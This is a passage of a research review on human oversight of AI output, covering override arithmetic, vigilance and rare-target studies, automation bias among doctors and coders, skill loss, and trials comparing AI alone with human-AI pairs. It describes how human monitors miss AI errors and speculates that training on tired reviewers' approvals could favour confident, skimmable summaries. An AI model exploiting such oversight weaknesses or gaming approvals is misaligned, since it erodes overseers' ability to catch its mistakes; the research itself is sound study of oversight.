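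Amin and colleagues plot one case in which the person already has two thirds of the AI's evidence. By their formulas, the pair does better than either alone only while the AI's information is between about 0.7 and 1.1 times as precise as the person's. Below that range the person does better alone, and above it the AI does. If the person already has 85% of the AI's evidence, the range disappears. Amin and colleagues conclude that if AI keeps improving and people keep using it in the same way, the AI alone will eventually do best.

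*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) also models how much weight people give the AI. When the person and the AI share enough evidence, a better AI can make the pair less accurate in absolute terms, which is worse than any result in the override table. The paper fits the model to records of 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from either GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8b. They gave the AI's information only about a quarter of the weight that an ideal reasoner would.

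AI help raised people's accuracy by 21 percentage points, but GPT-4o alone would have been more accurate than the person and AI together. With Llama, the pair and the AI alone were about equally accurate. People behaved almost the same way with both models, so the difference came from the AI's ability, much as the override formula predicts. If people had judged better when to trust the AI, accuracy would have risen by an estimated 2.6 points with GPT-4o and hardly at all with Llama. Both models date from 2024 and are far weaker than current ones, so the same habits would probably reduce accuracy more now.

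### Errors in the plan

The override formula treats each answer separately, but the parts of a project share a plan. Suppose agents write 100 parts of a program. A reviewer who wrongly rejects one part spoils only that part, but a planner who asks for the wrong program spoils all 100, even if each works as specified. A reviewer who compares each part with the plan will approve them all, because the error is in the plan itself.

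If a person's plan is right with probability $p$, and AI agents carry out a right plan successfully with probability $q$, the project succeeds with probability $pq$. When the person is right 90% of the time, raising $q$ from 95% to 99.9% lifts the success rate from 85.5% to 89.9%, and no further improvement in $q$ can raise it above 90%. This calculation is the strongest support for the claim that human judgment limits the quality of the result, but it assumes that nobody repairs a bad plan. If the person or an agent notices half of the bad plans in time to fix them, the maximum success rate rises to 95%.

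Faults are hard to repair when they enter early and are noticed late. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examined 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents, which the AI model Claude annotated. The fault typically entered 18% of the way through a run. In 56 runs it was in the plan, the brief or the rule for when to stop, so returning the agents to an earlier state would only have repeated it. In 68 runs, evidence against the error was available before the failure, but agents acted on it in only seven of them. When agents changed course, they usually changed their action but kept the mistaken belief behind it. Because every run failed, we can't tell from them how often teams recover from a bad plan. No people took part in these runs, but a fault in a human planner's brief would reach later steps in the same way.

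Later work builds on some review decisions, just as it builds on plans. *Human-on-the-Loop Orchestration for AI-Assisted Legal Discovery* (Sinha, Ranganathan and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that sort documents for a lawsuit, including those that a client may keep confidential. An early misclassification can spread unnoticed and invalidate the whole confidentiality review.

In the experiments in *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), involving users in planning made some of the AI's plans worse. Involving them while the agent carried out the plan made a significant difference in only one task, where they could correct the agent's choice of the wrong itinerary.

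The override arithmetic also applies to planning, where more is at stake. Suppose an AI drafts plans that are right 95% of the time. If a person editing them fixes 40% of the wrong plans and spoils 10% of the right ones, as in the table, only 87.5% end up right, which limits the accuracy of the whole project. But people usually know more about what they want than an AI can infer, so a human planner has better grounds for overruling an agent's interpretation of the goal than its choice of method.

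### Reviewing only some of the cases

A reviewer who lowers accuracy by checking every answer may still raise it by checking only the answers most likely to be wrong. Suppose an AI is 95% accurate overall but can flag a tenth of its answers as doubtful, and only 70% of those are right. If the reviewer from the table checked every answer, overall accuracy would fall to 87.5%. If they checked only the doubtful ones, accuracy on those would rise from 70% to 75%, and overall accuracy would rise to 95.5%. The reviewer should check only the kinds of cases on which the AI's accuracy is below 80%, their break-even point.

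How much review a system needs therefore depends on how well it flags its own errors. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about patient records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each system stated its confidence, and answers below a threshold were to go to a human reviewer. If $r$ is the share of cases reviewed, $u$ the AI's accuracy on the rest and $h$ the reviewer's success rate, then

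$$\text{reliability} = (1-r)u + rh$$

Of the two systems compared earlier, GPT-5.4 needed review for 39.2% of its cases to reach the 76% accuracy target, and Claude Sonnet 5 needed it for 29.6%. On their own, they were right in 72.8% and 72.5% of cases, respectively. Sonnet 5's confidence predicted its errors better. By the formula, about 84% of its unreviewed answers were right, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4.

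An average of 76% would require less review than this. Chatrath and colleagues assume that reviewers succeed in 90% of cases, and at that rate, reviewing even a random fifth of the cases would be enough to reach that average. But they set a stricter requirement, under which the threshold had to beat the target by five points on half of the cases and then meet it with 95% confidence on the other half. The two systems had estimated reliabilities of 83% and 86% as a result.

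No clinician reviewed the cases, so the 90% reviewer success rate is an assumption. It also caps the reliability that any system can reach. Sonnet 5 would still qualify if reviewers succeeded only 68% of the time, while GPT-5.4 would need about 81%. Comparisons at a single target are also noisy. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate alone, and Qwen's confidence was a better guide to whether its answers were correct, yet Qwen needed review for 61.9% of cases and MiniMax for 33.9%. This happened because Qwen's available thresholds were too far apart to match the target closely, so it overshot.

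Cases for human review can also be chosen by the evidence behind the AI's answers, rather than by its stated confidence. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) describes an AI that works out patients' successive rounds of treatment from their records. To reduce the remaining error to 5% among 136 patients, clinicians had to review 82% of them when cases were chosen at random, 62% when chosen by the AI's confidence, and 46% when chosen by the evidence behind each answer. These figures rest on the assumption that the clinicians' answers are always correct.

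That assumption is least safe for the low-confidence cases that selective review sends to people, because cases that are hard for the AI may also be hard for people. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw an AI's two leading answers to questions on which it had low confidence. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, they adopted it 61% of the time.

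## Experiments on whether people catch machine errors

The override formula depends on how often people correct a machine's errors and how often they replace its right answers with wrong ones. In the 1940s, psychologists began measuring how well people notice rare signals, such as those on a radar set.

### Long watches and rare targets

The British psychologist Norman Mackworth wanted to know why radar operators missed more signals as their shift went on. In experiments published in 1948, men watched a pointer move in steps around a blank dial for two hours and pressed a key when it occasionally made a double jump. After the first half-hour, the share of double jumps they missed rose by about ten percentage points and stayed there. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon* (2013) describes later experiments in which people monitored simulated video from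 several security cameras. They missed about 45% of threats when only two appeared in two hours.

Each pointer jump in Mackworth's test was over within a second, whereas the code in a pull request stays on the screen until the reviewer moves on. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws the same distinction for radiologists, who choose how long to look at each scan. Mackworth's result therefore applies better to someone watching an agent's commands scroll past than to someone reading the finished work.

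But people also miss things that stay in view if those things are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search artificial X-rays of baggage. When the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets they missed rose fourfold, as *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* recounts. One explanation is that people who seldom find anything give up each search sooner.

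Wolfe's group also tested radiologists at a Boston hospital on 100 breast-screening cases, many of them difficult. WBUR (2011) reports that the radiologists missed 12% of the cancers when they read all the cases in one sitting, with cancer in half of them. In ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare, they missed 30% of the same cancers. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches by people playing a baggage-screening game. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

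This matters for AI because a better AI makes fewer errors, so its reviewer sees them less often. Suppose a reviewer misses 12% of faults when half the items are faulty, and 30% when only one in 100 is. Out of 1,000 items, 60 faults get through in the first case and three in the second, so the better AI still gives a much better result. But its reviewer reads about 140 items for each fault caught, compared with about two in the first case.

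Some experiments cast doubt on how general the effect is. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), people answered faster when targets were rare, but many of the misses disappeared once they could correct their last answer. Some misses may be slips of the hand, which a reviewer could undo before the change is merged. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no extra misses for rare targets, even among novices, possibly because the task was easy.

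### Errors of omission and commission

Psychologists divide errors caused by automation bias into errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because an automated aid raised no alert, and errors of commission, where the person follows the aid's wrong instruction. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested for both in a simple flight simulation, reported in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999).

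Eighty students kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map. Over eight flights of about eight minutes each, they had to respond to 100 events by pressing a button. Half the students had an aid that announced events and gave instructions. The experimenters told them that the aid sometimes failed but that the gauges and map never did.

Skitka gives the results in *Automation*, a report for NASA. The aid raised no alert for six events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). On another six events, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions (65%), and nearly a quarter of students followed all six.

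The students guessed that the aid announced 81% of events when it actually announced 94%, so overestimating its reliability can't explain their errors. They apparently knew it was unreliable and still did not check the gauges often enough. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the monitoring made more errors of both kinds.

The aid still helped on balance. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. But the aid alone was right on 88, so the students added almost nothing to its accuracy, even though their gauges were always accurate.

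Working airline pilots made the same two errors in simulated flights run by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues. The pilots were also likely to "remember" cues that they had expected but that never appeared. If reviewers do the same, even their honest accounts of what they checked may be wrong.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a deeper difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the routine work and leave a person to step in when something unusual happens. The person then gets little practice at the routine work and has to handle only the cases the machine could not, which are often the hardest. As automation improves, interventions become rarer and the person becomes less prepared for them.

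Part of the difficulty is that people lose situation awareness, meaning their perception of the relevant facts about a system and their understanding of what those facts imply. Someone who writes a program learns which parts depend on which others, while someone who only monitors an agent has to work this out when something goes wrong. A person monitoring an agent can therefore have the skill to fix a fault and still be slow to fix it, or fail to recognise it.

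### Doctors given wrong advice

Trials have also tested whether doctors catch errors in advice from language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports one from the summer of 2025, with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o or ordinary reference material. The researchers left the GPT-4o recommendations unaltered for half the doctors and planted errors in three of the six for the other half.

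Graders who did not know which advice each doctor had received scored the first group's reasoning at 84.9% and the second group's at 73.3%, a gap of 14 percentage points after adjustment. If the whole gap came from the three altered cases, it was about 28 points on those cases. The trial had no group without AI, so some of the gap may have arisen because the second group lacked good advice on those cases rather than because it believed bad advice.

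*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) separated these effects by recording doctors' answers before they saw the AI's, and used errors the AI had made by itself. Forty-six dermatology doctors from 21 countries each answered 16 questions, then saw an answer with citations from a system built on the model Llama 4 Scout and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 decisions, the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong. The doctors kept their right answer in 31 of these (65%) and gave it up in the other 17.

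Whether doctors kept their own right answer when the AI's was wrong seems to have depended largely on the AI's citations. They kept it in 23 of 25 cases when they judged that none of the citations supported the AI's answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and doctors who already found an answer convincing may have read its citations more generously. Still, the result is consistent with an earlier experiment, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), in which visual explanations did not protect clinicians from systematically biased AI advice.

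### People overseeing agents

A person has more to check in an agent's finished work than in a single diagnosis. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. Most described themselves as intermediate programmers, six as beginners and seven as advanced. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had an obvious defect that made the automatic checks fail, and in the last two it had a silent defect that the checks did not detect. The researchers had told everyone that the checks covered only basic functions.

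In one task, the code was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's total, but the agent's version ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this error, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each attempt got:

| Stage reached | Cases, out of 71 |
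|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the compulsory checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways. Most people who missed a defect had checked something. More defects were missed through general checks, such as asking the agent to look over its own code, than for any other reason. In five cases, people misread output they had produced that exposed the defect.

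In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained, participants rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five. Their average confidence was almost as high in these cases as when they fixed the defect, so asking reviewers whether they are sure would reveal little about whether they had missed something. Their own sense of how thoroughly they had checked was a somewhat better guide. They spent nearly twice as long on tasks where they caught the defect (10.8 minutes, compared with 5.8), although part of that time presumably went on fixing it.

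Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Seeing an obvious defect may also help people fix silent ones, but perhaps not for long. When a silent defect came directly after an obvious one, people fixed 12 of 24. When one correct task came in between, they fixed one of 11. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence that a single success can restore misplaced trust.

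*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on a web-browsing agent. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. The agent made its own errors, and its interface listed every step it had taken, with summaries and screenshots.

In the first experiment, participants set the agent tasks and could step in at any point. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common fault, which occurred six times, was that the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer.

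The second experiment compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. Participants caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of its steps, 52% with a written summary containing citations, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, which may explain some of the difference. But participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's steps looked sensible, and a flowchart shows those steps without showing whether the agent carried them out correctly.

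Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built a new display around the list of requirements and assumptions, with links to the evidence for each. When participants correctly identified an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display, compared with 271 with the old one. They did not identify more errors, and the reported percentages imply that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence on a seven-point scale was 4.8 with the new display, compared with 3.6 with the old one.

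### Loss of skill

If skill helps people catch errors, it matters whether using AI erodes that skill. The best-known evidence comes from a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* by Budzyń and colleagues, at four Polish colonoscopy centres that had introduced an AI to point out possible growths. The study compared colonoscopies done without the AI before and after the centres introduced it. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from about 28% to about 22%.

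The study involved experienced doctors and real patients. But the doctors weren't randomly assigned to use AI, so other changes over those months, such as a different mix of patients, could account for some of the fall. The study also doesn't show whether doctors had lost the ability to spot growths or had come to expect a prompt. Practice without the AI might reverse either problem, though probably at different speeds.

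Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's irony to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that people's oversight weakens as they rely on agents more. They argue that reliable oversight takes critical thinking, knowledge of the field and awareness of what the agent is doing. People maintain these by looking for evidence, weighing alternatives and doing the work themselves. Those who hand the work to agents do less of this, and newcomers may never learn to do it.

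They add that the decline could reinforce itself. Developers often train AI systems on people's approvals and ratings, and tired overseers tend to approve confident summaries that are easy to skim. If developers count those approvals as successes, training will produce more such summaries, making careful oversight even less likely.

The evidence for the first part of this argument is suggestive. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on automation, early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, and developers' own accounts of losing concentration. None of this evidence comes from tracking people who review agents over months and measuring how many errors they catch. Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop as a possibility, without an experiment that shows it happening.

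They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the person to authorise actions in a plan already under way. That difference does make agents harder to oversee, but it doesn't show how quickly people lose skill. In the coding experiment, people with more experience of agents caught about as many silent defects as others did, which is slight evidence against a large loss of skill. But people who use agents heavily may have started with more skill.

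### Refusing good advice

People can also trust a machine too little, which psychologists call algorithm aversion, after experiments that Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey published in 2015. In them, people who had seen an algorithm's forecasts, including its mistakes, were less willing to rely on it than people who had not, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster.

In the dermatology experiment, doctors made more errors by refusing the AI's good advice than by accepting its bad advice. In 171 decisions the doctor was wrong at first and the AI was right, and the doctors kept their wrong answer in 61 of them (36%). It was much rarer for the doctor to be right at first and the AI wrong, and doctors then switched to the wrong answer at almost the same rate, 17 times in all (35%). The counts from Chanda and colleagues imply that the AI alone would have been right in about 87.5% of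 decisions, five percentage points more than the doctors who used it.

A general warning to trust AI less would probably have made these doctors less accurate. It might have saved some of the 17 right answers, but it could also have added to the 61 refusals. In the flight simulation, checking carried little risk because the gauges were always right. Whether people rely on a machine too much or too little depends partly on whether they have a better source to check it against.

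Whether people answer before or after seeing the AI's answer may matter too. The dermatologists committed to an answer first, which Mitchell and colleagues recommend to keep people from anchoring on a machine's suggestion. But answering first may also encourage people to defend a wrong answer. The experiment can't measure how large that effect is, because every doctor answered first.

### Which aids help

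Skitka and colleagues tested several remedies on another 144 students, 48 working alone and the rest in pairs. Adding a second person did not reduce either kind of error, and neither did telling students that they must verify every instruction or displaying the word "Verify" beside each one. Students who were taught about the two kinds of error beforehand followed an average of 2.59 of six false instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. Questioning an instruction on the screen is presumably easier than noticing that an alert is missing.

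Making people accountable has had mixed results. When Mosier and colleagues imposed accountability on pilots, their performance did not change significantly. But pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Feeling accountable may make people more careful, or careful people may be more likely to feel accountable.

The rare-target effect is also hard to reduce. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews failed attempts, including making people wait before answering and using an eye tracker to show them where they had not yet looked. Becker and colleagues had more success with planted targets. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, with a T in only a tenth of the displays. Adding 50 displays with feedback helped the students find more of the real targets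 without causing more false alarms, whether half or all of the added displays contained a T.

Airports project images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, mainly to train and monitor staff. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in agents' work in the same way. In a later experiment by Becker and colleagues, the benefit went mainly to targets that resembled the planted ones, so planted refund bugs might do little to help a reviewer notice a security hole. False alarms may also be a problem. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that when Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, only a burst of frequent targets with feedback worked, and it increased false alarms.

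Warnings about particular answers have shown more promise. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors trained to use AI diagnosed six cases with access to GPT-5.1's recommendations. The researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three cases. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light rating for each case, based on the judgment of three other language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9 points.

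The trial tested the two cues together, so it can't show which of them worked. Besides reminding doctors to be careful, the traffic light shows them which answers to doubt. If it produced the gain, that may be because a second AI found errors that doctors would otherwise have missed, rather than because the doctors became more vigilant.

Feedback may also help. In the coding experiment, participants saw the results of their first three tasks before starting the next three. They fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. About the same proportion did some extra checking in both rounds, but in the second they were better at recognising what they had found. Practice and suspicion could each explain part of this improvement. One participant said the results "made me think there might be a trap".

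### Laboratory tasks and working experts

That suspicion is a problem for nearly all of these experiments. Half of the doctors' cases and two thirds of the coding tasks contained planted errors, and half of the answers in the last web-browsing experiment were wrong. Someone who reviews a good agent's output at work sees errors much less often and has no experimenter to make them wary. If code review resembles visual search, working reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors than these figures suggest. The radiologists provide an unusually direct comparison, because they read the same cancer cases in both settings and did worse at work.

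Other differences favour the working expert. A developer usually knows the program and its users, can consult colleagues, and must deal with the consequences of a fault. A participant who spends a few minutes on an unfamiliar function has none of these advantages and little reason to care about the result. One participant told Dissanayake and colleagues that the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would have checked a serious one more.

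The choice of errors affects the results at least as much as the choice of participants. Across the six coding tasks, the share of silent defects that participants fixed ranged from 8% to 75%. An experimenter could therefore make people seem very poor or fairly reliable at catching errors by choosing different bugs, and nobody knows which bugs best resemble the errors that current agents make. The 39% average applies only to these defects and participants, so it can't serve as a general value for the correction rate in the override formula.

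Most of the sessions also lasted a few hours at most, too short to show the loss of skill that Mitchell and colleagues fear or the experience a reviewer gains with a particular agent. To measure these effects, researchers would have to plant known errors in experts' ordinary work over many months, much as airports do with X-ray images.

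## Experiments comparing AI alone with AI plus a human

Counting the errors people catch in an AI's work leaves out their other changes, such as adding something the AI missed or rewriting a passage that was already good. A fuller test compares finished work from three groups, called the arms of a trial: people alone, AI alone, and people using AI. Without the AI-only arm, a trial can show that AI helps people, but not whether people using AI do better than AI alone.

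### Thirteen models and 500 professionals

For *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) recruited over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to do tasks from their own professions. Merali randomly assigned them to work without AI or with one of 13 language models, from Llama 2 to GPT-5. Tasks took about 26 minutes on average. Participants earned $15 for acceptable work and another $15 if an experienced professional graded it at least 5 out of 7.

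For five of the nine tasks, Merali also collected answers from the models alone, and experts graded them by the same standard. These five tasks needed only analysis and writing, such as choosing between three steel suppliers or planning a cosmetics firm's response to a viral complaint. There are no AI-only results for the other four tasks, which involved more steps or outside tools, such as making a chart in a spreadsheet.

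People without AI averaged 3.5 on the five tasks. The other average grades were:

| | AI alone | Person using the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker models | 3.3 to 3.7 | about 4.3 |
| Strongest models | 5 to over 6 | about 4.3 |

With a weaker model, the human and AI together did better than either alone, a result called complementarity. With the strongest models, the pair did much worse than the AI alone. Merali also compared grades with training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Each tenfold increase in compute raised the AI's own grade by 0.51 points, while the grade of people using the AI changed by −0.03.

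Merali concludes that people actively made the best models' work worse. They had a financial reason not to, because handing in the strongest models' answers unchanged would usually have earned the bonus. Perhaps they couldn't tell that the AI's answer was better than their own. Or many of them may never have seen such a good answer. The AI-only answers came from giving a model the whole task, whereas a participant could ask for help with one paragraph and write the rest. Participants rated how much they used the AI at 3.6 out of 5 on average. The trial was not designed to separate these explanations. If the second is right, the loss came from planning, in how people divided the work, as well as from editing.

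### How flat the line is

When Merali presented the results online, one reader estimated from the plotted averages that quality rose by about 0.3 points per tenfold increase in compute, instead of staying flat. Merali replied that each point was the average for one model, and that some models had more submissions than others. The calculation adjusted for this and for some models having received harder tasks by chance. Another reader objected that the points were noisy and that the flat line seemed to depend on two outliers, one very high and one very low.

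The flat slope comes from 167 submissions and has a standard error of 0.155, so the data are consistent with anything from a fall of 0.33 points to a rise of 0.27 points per tenfold increase in compute. At the top of that range, people using AI would be improving about half as fast as the AI itself. The evidence that the two slopes differ is stronger. The gap is about 0.54 points, with an uncertainty range of roughly 0.1 to 1.0, so quality very probably rose more slowly with a person involved, though it may still have risen. These ranges treat every submission as independent. With so few models, one unusual model could shift the line by more than these ranges allow for.

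Merali also found that task time fell by about 8% for each year of model progress. Together with the flat line, this suggests that people limited the quality of the work while its speed kept improving. But the two results come from different comparisons. The speed trend uses the models' release dates, and treats people without AI as if they had a model from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. The flat line uses training compute and leaves out people without AI. Merali's regression tables make it possible to compare time and quality in both ways for the five analysis and writing tasks (uncertainty ranges in brackets):

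| Comparison | Change in time | Change in grade |
|---|---|---|
| Per year of release date, including people without AI | −11% (−19% to −2%) | +0.38 (+0.17 to +0.60) |
| Per tenfold compute, AI users only | −5% (−19% to +11%) | −0.03 (−0.33 to +0.27) |

Both speed and quality improved in the first comparison, and neither changed detectably in the second. But the first comparison combines the benefit of a better AI with the benefit of having any AI, which raised grades by 0.8 points on these tasks and could explain much of the upward trend. The trial is therefore weak evidence that better models make people faster without improving their work, but much stronger evidence that people using the best models produced worse work than those models did alone.

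It is less clear how far this applies to ordinary work. Most participants came from the online platform Prolific. Merali screened out about 90% of applicants, and 79% of those who remained had at least three years of professional experience. But participants wrote about invented companies for a small fee, using a text-only chatbot with few of the tools that AI products now offer. Someone whose job depends on the result might take more care, or know enough to improve a good draft.

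### Better models and better translations

Quality did rise with better models in an earlier experiment by the same researcher. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) had 300 professional translators complete 1,800 short translations from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic, again with one of 13 models or none. Expert translators graded the results out of seven. Each tenfold increase in model compute cut the time taken by 12.3% and raised the grade by 0.25 points.

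The two experiments may conflict less than they seem to, because a rise of 0.25 points lies just inside the uncertainty range for the consultants, analysts and managers. The difference could also be real, since a translator can check each sentence against the original, while someone writing a crisis plan has no original to check against. A translator who gets a better draft may simply have less to correct.

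The translation experiment had no AI-only arm, so it can't show whether the translators improved the AI's drafts or made them worse. Merali did compare speed gains between slower and faster translators, grouped by how quickly they had completed a first task without AI. With each tenfold increase in compute, the slower half cut their time by 21.1% and the faster half by 4.9%.

### Averages over many experiments

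The meta-analysis *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, each of which tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare different kinds of score, it used Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23).

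Most of those systems predate generative AI, such as language models. In *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), the same three researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, analyzed only studies of generative AI. They had AI agents find the papers, decide which ones qualified and extract the numbers, and they plan to keep adding new studies. Almost none of the studies were in the earlier set, but the pattern was the same. Over 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that could include AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the person and the AI working separately (g = −0.35).

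If scores follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.35 means that a random result from the better party would beat a random result from the combination about 60% of the time. The average loss is moderate, but results varied widely between experiments. Excluding eight outliers among the 54 experiments reduced the gap to 0.20. The larger loss in the newer analysis isn't good evidence that combinations have become worse since 2024, because the uncertainty ranges overlap and the tasks differ.

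There are other reasons for caution. Fewer than one in ten comparisons had an AI-only result, and the experiments that measured one may be unusual. Using the better of two measured scores as the standard also puts the combination at a slight disadvantage, because the higher score is more likely to have benefited from luck. The agents may also have misread some papers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check, and an AI from another company checked a further 30.

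Judging by these averages, a firm is usually better off with a person using AI than with a person working without it. If the firm could also use the AI alone, the best choice on average is whichever of the person or the AI performs better alone, unless there is reason to expect their combination to be an exception.

### Doctors with a chatbot

Trials with doctors show that combining a human with AI can fall short even when each has something to add. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* summarises a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Doctors with a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

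A trial from April 2026 used a stronger model and more realistic cases. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, since revised) drew on questions about real patients that general doctors had sent to specialists. Specialists helped rate 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, by how much good or harm each would do. A plan lost marks for including a harmful action or leaving out a helpful one, and serious mistakes counted most.

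Each of 101 American doctors wrote plans for six cases. They did two with ordinary reference sources, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resources they liked. Access to AI improved their plans, but doctors using AI still scored below leading models working alone. In the 222 cases where doctors consulted the chatbot, they sent an average of 1.8 messages, and those who sent more did no better.

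The researchers read the conversations and found that doctors had often left out good suggestions from the AI. They calculated that if the doctors had added every AI suggestion to their own plans, the merged plans would have scored higher than both the doctors' plans and the AI's advice. So the doctors and the AI made different mistakes, and the doctors lost much of the possible gain by leaving out the AI's suggestions.

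The scoring makes merging look somewhat better than it might be in a clinic. The experts rated medical harm and ignored cost, so an expensive test could count in a plan's favour if it helped the patient at all. The merged plans also had to beat only the AI's advice from these short conversations, which may be an easier standard than advice from the same model with full instructions. Some doctors may have left out routine advice or follow-up because they didn't think they needed to write it down.

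A second AI can sometimes give the second opinion instead of a person. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues also had models review each other's plans, which helped when a strong model made the final revision. Models from different companies did better together than one model reviewing itself, so it is useful for the reviewer to make different mistakes from the model that wrote the plan.

Other medical evidence is mixed. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found only ten peer-reviewed studies that met their criteria. In those that tested humans alone, AI alone and the two together, the combination did not always beat AI alone. In the colonoscopy experiment discussed earlier, endoscopists using AI were more accurate than either endoscopists or AI alone. According to *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration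 in medical decision-making*, they did better because the AI's advice influenced them considerably more when it was right than when it was wrong. They appeared to weigh the AI's reliability against their own in each case.

### What separates gains from losses

Relative skill is the clearest difference between the combinations that gained and those that lost. In the 2024 meta-analysis, the combination beat both parties when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), and lost to the AI when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for several tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate in both of these:

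| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Their explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. The pattern fits the override arithmetic and Merali's results, where people improved the work of weak models and did worse than strong ones. But relative skill is an average across cases, so a weaker party can still help if it knows which cases to leave alone.

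The type of task also matters, though its effect is hard to separate from that of relative skill. In the 2024 analysis, combinations did worse when people chose between fixed options (g = −0.27) and seemed to do better when they created something, such as text or an image (g = 0.19). The second estimate came from only 34 comparisons and is compatible with no gain. Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that a person could supply the idea while the AI filled in routine detail. Merali's tasks also involved creating a document, and people still did worse than the best models. In the 2026 analysis, AI outperformed people by a wide margin on decisions, but the two were closer on creative work. The apparent advantage of creative tasks may therefore come partly from AI having been weaker at them. If so, it would shrink as AI improves.

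A recent advertising study is further evidence that combining people with AI can make creative work worse. *The problem with 'human in the loop' AI?* (Kahn, 2025) reports that researchers at New York University and Emory University compared beauty advertisements made by human experts, by AI, and by experts whose work AI then edited. The AI's advertisements got 19% more clicks, and those that AI had edited did worse than the experts' originals. But people were almost a third less likely to buy the product if they learned that AI had made the advertisement. The study didn't test the more usual arrangement, in which AI makes the first version and a person edits it.

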